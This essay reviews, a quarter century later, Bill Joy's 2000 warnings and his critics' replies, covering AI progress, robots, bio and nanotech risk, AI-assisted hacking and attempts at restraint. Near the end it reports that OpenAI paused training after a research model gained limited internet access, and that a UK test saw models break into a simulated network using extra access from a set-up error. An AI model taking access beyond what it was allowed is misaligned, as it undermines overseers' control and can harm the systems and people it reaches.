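Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Amodei's number is a guess, and *The Price of Progress* used the falling price of running models, while Epoch measured the cost of training them. Still, later work points the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, put many benchmarks on one scale and found gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates. One outlier, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives a halving time of two months. A reader objected that two or three models drove that result, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The objection seems good, because any later model looks efficient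 compared with a wasteful one.

So Kurzweil was right about machine learning, although better development tools, the only reason he gave at Stanford, explain little of the progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes almost two years' worth of progress to one invention, the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It also finds that better algorithms contributed only about half as much as using more computation. None of this covers the operating systems and office programs that Joy joked about.

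Go provided a more direct test of Holland's position. In March 2016, seven months after Holland died, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. One neural network, trained on about 30 million positions from games between people, proposed promising moves. Another, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated who was winning. The program then searched only the most promising lines of play, not every position. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo easily.

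Holland was right that speed alone was not enough for Go. But he also thought that science must understand intelligence far better before anyone could build it, and AlphaGo is evidence against this. Its makers could not have written down what makes a Go position good, and neither can the best players. In Holland's defense, AlphaGo did draw on decades of mathematical work on learning from reward, but a theory of how a machine can learn requires much less understanding than a theory of what intelligence is.

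Koza worried about the amount of computation required, 10^15 operations for about one second of brain activity. At that rate, a program for every second of a thirty-year life, about 950 million seconds, would take roughly 10^24 operations. Meta reported using about forty times as many, 3.8 × 10^25, to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. NVIDIA describes a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips that could perform 10^24 operations in under two hours at its peak 16-bit rate.

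The comparison is loose for three reasons. Koza's number depends on one person's memory, nobody needs a separate program for each second of life, and training a neural network wastes far fewer attempts than genetic programming because it calculates which way to adjust each of billions of numbers. Even so, several companies turned out to be able to afford a total that looked like a barrier in 2000.

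Moravec had imagined spending on this scale in 1974, when he proposed wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars, to evolve algorithms on. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if computing power drives progress, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest. Hanson meant this as a challenge, but AI companies have since done the first part, giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

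### Machine intelligence

Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet on his prediction against Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, with $20,000 at stake. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules, under which three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece.

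Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran an easier version of the Turing test. They released their results in 2025 and published them in a journal in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part, some as judges and others as the people they chatted with. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73 percent of the time, far more often than they picked the actual human.

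That figure depended on instructions telling the model to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture. Without them it fell to 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, which suggests that some judges were close to guessing. A second experiment with 205 new participants extended the chats to fifteen minutes, and judges still took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time. Judges mostly made small talk and took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

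Fifteen minutes of small talk is a much easier test than two hours with a determined judge, so Kurzweil has not won yet, though he probably will. Barnett's question about the bet on a forecasting site, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), stood at 85 percent in October 2025. *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014) reports that Kurzweil also expected a long period of doubtful claims that machines had passed, and he was right. The result may not matter much by the time the bet is settled. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, notes that AI researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

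Results from late 2026 are better evidence of intelligence than passing for a bored student. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that November that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been unproven since the late 1970s. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, with the standard set-up and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

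Forecasters still disagree about how much remains to be done. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work. Erdil represents the cautious side of the argument, so his estimate suggests that doubt like Holland's has weakened considerably.

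Joy reasoned from computing power to an intelligent robot by 2030, and he deserves credit for being right about the intelligence. Kurzweil wrongly expected the programs to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The general idea of neural networks did come from the brain, but engineers built the programs by training large networks to predict text that people had written, and then rewarding them for good answers.

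Kelly's million specialist minds have not arrived either. AlphaGo fitted his forecast because it could only play Go, but later models write software, hold conversations and prove theorems with the same set of learned numbers. Their abilities are still uneven, which partly supports Kelly's view. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. That unevenness is closer to the differences between educated people than to the narrow specialization Kelly predicted.

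### Robots

Moravec correctly forecast a robot vacuum cleaner that would map rooms and empty itself into a dustbin in its dock, but these features first appeared in separate products. In 2003 Kärcher, a German maker of cleaning equipment, sold a robot that emptied itself at its dock but moved around without a map. Neato's XV-11, released in 2010, mapped rooms with a laser, but its owner had to empty it. The Roomba i7+ combined the two features for a mass market in 2018, about eight years later than Moravec had forecast.

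Moravec's own company, Seegrid, was building factory vehicles that steered by camera in 2004, with about the computing power he had described at Stanford. The hundreds of thousands he expected came later, and most used a different method. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had put its millionth warehouse robot to work, but most of these navigate by reading markers on the floor, much like the 1980s machines Moravec wanted to replace, because it was cheaper to rebuild the warehouse to suit the robot. His approach has done better on the road, where driverless taxis steer by detailed three-dimensional maps and have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2020.

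Nobody sold a universal robot in 2010, or for many years afterwards. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot priced at $20,000, with deliveries to start in 2026. Neo is meant to do different chores, as a universal robot would. But 1X planned for a human operator to control it remotely when it met a chore it did not know, so it does not yet qualify as one of Moravec's first-generation robots.

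The order of events is more surprising than the delay. Moravec expected abstract reasoning to come last. In the exchange with Hanson, he called it a "giant mistake" to pursue full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", because most of what people know is unconscious. He wanted robots to repeat the evolution of the brain from the bottom up. Nearly the opposite happened, and machines were proving theorems before they could reliably clean a bathroom.

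Moravec was better placed than most to foresee that robots would lag behind machine intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988) he had pointed out that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He also told Hanson that intelligence would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He was right, but he did not foresee that people would type most of it onto the internet, where a program with no body could learn from it. No comparable store exists of what physical tasks feel like, such as lifting a wet plate, which is probably a large part of why household robots are later than forecast.

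### Hofstadter changes his mind

In 2000 Hofstadter thought that thinking machines were a very long way off. As late as June 2022 he was unimpressed. He published in *The Economist* some nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When they asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 gave a date.

A year later he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that his core beliefs were collapsing. Computers had mastered one thing after another that he had thought beyond their reach, including Go, and he now expected machines to overtake people soon. He said the thought frightened and depressed him, and that such machines might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

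Hofstadter did not come to like what programs like GPT-4 wrote. In an essay for *The Atlantic* that July, he described reading a piece that GPT-4 had written in his voice, at a reader's request, to explain why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it nothing like him and gave his own account of how the book came about.

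## What became of the dangers Joy named and of relinquishment

### The written replies

Kurzweil disagreed with Joy less than the laughter at Stanford had suggested. In *Promise and Peril* that October, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He wrote that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it came from a general trend towards making things smaller, which many laboratories pursued for different reasons. A ban, he argued, would push the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and others who ignore rules. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, along with regulation, police surveillance and technical defences.

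Kurzweil's objection that relinquishment would drive work underground is serious only when the work is cheap. A secret group is unlikely to build an assembler when well-funded laboratories have failed to, but altering a virus takes far less money. Joy distrusted defences against engineered viruses. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that a defence would have to stop every such virus, including those nobody had seen before, but this is true only if the aim is to prevent all harm.

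John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher, thought Joy had left society out of his argument. In the 1950s people predicted a miniature nuclear plant in every house. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) pointed out that protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed nuclear development to a crawl. Consumers were already doing the same to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid added that prophets of doom such as Malthus help prevent what they predict, because people act on their warnings.

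Society does slow technologies down, but not necessarily the ones Joy feared. In 2024 a Philippine court halted the commercial growing of golden rice, the vitamin A rice that Joy had said was probably a good thing. Boycotts work by taking away a company's customers, so they would not stop someone engineering a plague.

Brown and Duguid were right that useful molecular machines were probably decades away, but wrong that machines would lack common sense "for a long time to come", unless twenty-odd years counts as a long time. Raj Reddy, founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, made a worse prediction. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he told a conference in October 2000 that none of the predictions by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots more capable than people. Companies now spend hundreds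 of billions a year on AI, though most of it goes on data centres rather than robots.

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Joy argued for extreme caution, and Dyson took the opposite extreme on request, to make the debate interesting. Dyson described the debate two years later in The New York Review of Books, where he accepted that the dangers were real but called Joy's remedy censorship. His best evidence was that biologists had already restrained themselves. When they learned to splice genes in the 1970s, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a halt, and laboratories around the world stopped for ten months while two conferences worked out rules. The rules forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson knew of no serious harm to health from gene splicing in the twenty-five years that followed.

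This example supports Joy more than Dyson allowed, because banning an experiment before anyone has tried it is relinquishment. It also conflicts with the passage Dyson quoted from John Milton, who wanted to punish books only after they had done damage. Dyson's real objection was to governments making the decision, and by 2003 Joy held a similar view. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he did not want the government to do it and that scientists "have to police themselves".

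Dyson more seriously weakened Joy's favourite precedent by pointing out that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and kept developing new weapons on a large scale until it collapsed. Scheinin (2001) reports in *Guiding Science* that Joy himself cited a vaccine-resistant anthrax, made by Russian scientists in 1990, at a forum in San Francisco's Grace Cathedral a month after Davos. He meant it as a warning about biology, but it also showed how little a treaty without inspections had achieved. Dyson still thought the treaty worth having because it gives other countries legal grounds to complain.

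At the same forum James Heath, a nanotechnology researcher at UCLA, told Joy that nanobots were "science fiction". Heath was well placed to judge, because he worked on molecular electronics, the field whose progress had revived Joy's fear of assemblers. Scheinin reports that Joy again answered with biology, saying that Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice had just created a disease that killed the mice. This is a good example of an accident, but it doesn't involve nanobots.

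The panel also pressed Joy on what people would lose through relinquishment. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether people should give up understanding the human genome because somebody might misuse it. Joy said he could imagine forgoing a gene therapy for a child with cancer if the research endangered everyone else. In 2012 doctors in Philadelphia used such a therapy to treat six-year-old Emily Whitehead for leukaemia with her own genetically altered immune cells, and she recovered. Joy never said which genetic research he would stop, so nobody can tell whether his proposal would have prevented that treatment.

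### Joy's later views

Joy published a list of remedies in the *Washington Post*, which Dyson quotes. He called for a scientists' oath, an international body to examine new dangers in public, stricter liability backed by insurance, and international control of knowledge too dangerous to sell. The last remedy was to relinquish whatever was too dangerous to exist at all.

Joy had left Sun by the time he spoke to Reiss in 2003. He said he stood by everything he had written and that very few of the criticisms were "well-considered". He had drafted two books but published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second proposed solutions that did not satisfy him.

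In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil wrote a *New York Times* article together after scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and published its genome. In the passage that Boing Boing (2005) quoted, they called publishing the genome "extremely foolish", because making the virus from its sequence would be easier than making an atomic bomb from its design. Joy had at last named a specific piece of knowledge that he wanted people to withhold. Withholding it was the kind of fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had recommended in 2000, so in practice their positions were close.

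The article worried Joy's new partners at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, and they raised $200 million to invest in defences against pandemics and biological attack. Joy had dismissed shields against engineered diseases in a few lines of his 2000 *Wired* essay, but in his TED conference talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (Joy, 2006), he listed the defences that were missing, including new antiviral drugs, rapid tests and vaccines that companies could make quickly.

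Joy still denied that more technology could solve the problem, and he wanted limits on access to dangerous information. He also proposed that a company selling a new drug should have to satisfy an insurer's actuary instead of a regulator. Insurance may well make firms careful about ordinary accidents, but it would do much less about a pandemic, since no insurer could pay for one and the premium would be a guess.

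Joy's recent public remarks have been mostly about other subjects. Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements* reprints the abstract of his Berkeley talk on fifty years of computing. According to the abstract, the talk would include "some thoughts on managing technology" and on the future of AI. The abstract does not mention relinquishment, and it describes Joy as an investor in an AI company.

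### Nanotechnology

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" within 20 years. That period ended in the spring of 2020, and nobody had built an assembler by December 2026. Chemists have made molecules that rotate or move along a track, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2016. Other researchers fold DNA into chosen shapes or design new proteins with AI. These are advances in placing atoms, but each product does a narrow job, and none is a general machine that can build other things, let alone copies of itself. Most of the nanotechnology on sale is in coatings, fabrics and lubricants.

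By 2004, Drexler no longer thought accidental gray goo was likely. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could hold its machinery in fixed positions and depend on supplies that do not occur in nature, so nothing in it could escape and feed on the biosphere. If they were right, Joy's "simple laboratory accident" was never likely. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but it would be very difficult and gain them little, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted it banned. They worried more about ordinary weapons that such factories might produce in quantity.

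Joy may have helped prevent assemblers from being built. The United States began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and its early publicity drew on Drexler's ideas, but the money went to materials science. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis suggests that this was "possibly" because of fears like those in Joy's essay, and he regrets it. He cites no document or witness. A simpler explanation is that prominent chemists, above all the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, said publicly that assemblers could not work, and an agency that believed them would have had reason to reject the idea without Joy's warnings.

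### Biology

Scientists soon confirmed that a genome sequence can be enough to recreate a virus. In 2002, a team at Stony Brook in New York announced that it had made poliovirus from its genome sequence. Researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and in 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Joy was right that such work needs nothing as rare as plutonium. But trained virologists did it in equipped laboratories, so it does not show that "knowledge alone" is enough for a beginner.

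No individual or small group is known to have released an engineered contagious disease. The nearest case is the anthrax that somebody posted to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, sent it. He fits Joy's picture of an extreme individual, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, and a government laboratory fits Moravec's guess about the source of the danger better than it fits Joy's idea of someone working in a basement.

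Twenty-six years without such an attack are weaker evidence that the risk is low than they seem. If the chance of an attack were 2 percent every year, there would still be a 59 percent chance of seeing none in that time.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested the defences that Joy had written off. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines based on it before the end of the year. Moravec had predicted "considerable damage" followed by a huge mobilisation, which is roughly what happened, with millions dead before most people could get a vaccine. The episode also complicates what Joy and Kurzweil wrote in 2005, because the published sequence let vaccine makers start at once. The origin of the virus is still in dispute. Some intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident, and if they are right, that would support Joy's remark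 to Walker that he feared a normal venture going wrong more than a James Bond villain.

AI could in principle supply the skill that a sequence lacks. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is the best direct evidence against Joy's claim about knowledge, but few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, a long time at the present pace of AI development.

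The companies are more cautious about their newer models. OpenAI has applied its "High" biological risk level since July 2025, on the grounds that a model might help a novice make a known threat. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. In November Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. The levels are precautions, and a company can assign one without having shown that anyone could make a weapon.

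The closest thing to gray goo in current science also comes from biology. Most of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (December 2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that a bacterium built from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Drexler's tough artificial "bacteria" were dangerous for much the same reason. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it was at least a decade away.

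### Computers

Joy's worst misjudgement of danger was in his own field, computing. He wrote that replication in a computer network "at worst" disables a machine or takes down a network. Kurzweil likewise offered computer viruses as a reassuring test case because they did little harm compared with the benefits of computers. Within ten years Stuxnet, a worm that copied itself from machine to machine, had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In 2017 another worm, WannaCry, did the kind of harm Joy had described and took down networks, but British hospitals by then depended on them and had to cancel thousands of appointments.

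Joy foresaw part of this. In May 2000, according to The Harvard Crimson, he compared a future "self-propagating bomb" to the "I Love You" virus, which had just spread around the world, though he was using the virus to illustrate a worse danger elsewhere. He later worried about the network itself. In Scientific American's *The Coming Entanglement* (2012), a conversation with Danny Hillis, he said that traffic had become concentrated in a few large centres for economic reasons, so a few failures could cascade and remove 80 percent of capacity. He and Hillis were sketching a simpler second network for emergencies but had found no business case for it.

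The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 resemble Joy's account of knowledge-enabled harm more than anything that has happened in biology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open AI models, or with illicitly resold access to better ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. The attackers needed no rare materials or large facility of their own, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

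But the British agency also said that the attacks were faster and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. For now, this is strong evidence against Joy's belief that defence cannot keep up, but that may soon change. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run. A real network would be harder to break into, because the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access. Still, Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones at such work.

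### Who has given anything up?

Governments, scientists and companies have all tried, or at least proposed, some form of restraint since Joy wrote.

| Step | What it stops or would stop | Position in December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Ended; officials replaced it with case-by-case review | Funding agencies |
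| Mirror-life warning, December 2024 | Creating mirror bacteria | Voluntary | Mainly research funders |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing AI far beyond human ability | A petition | Nobody named |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | A bill, not law | It would create a federal AI department |
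| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and testing its most capable models | Over | The company |

The mirror-life proposal comes closest to what Joy wanted. Kate Adamala and colleagues asked scientists not to create the organisms and funders not to pay for attempts, before anybody knew how to make them. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. The group exempted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, so this is the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil favored. It was also unusually easy because no company was earning money from mirror bacteria, and Joy had always thought profit would be the main obstacle.

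The profits in AI are enormous. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely, and strong public support. Joy set no such conditions, but he did say that somebody would have to inspect laboratories, which the statement does not mention. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced would have legal force, but it faces the difficulty Joy foresaw of separating forbidden work from permitted work. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the traits listed in the bill describe existing products.

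OpenAI's pause was a different kind of act, because the company stopped to fix a problem and gave up no knowledge. As it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it stopped training after a research model gained limited access to the internet, then resumed with that access cut off. The pause does show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for eleven days, which many people would have doubted.

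Verification has made the least progress. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but in 2000 the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and countries were still negotiating one. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies, and the convention still has no inspectors. Joy had predicted this resistance, and it came from the government whose restraint he had held up as the model.

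AI may be easier to police than biology in one respect. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can see, whereas Joy expected the technologies he warned about to need no large facilities. Inspectors could therefore start by counting chips and checking what they are used for. This would work only before or during training, because a finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it and run it on far fewer machines.
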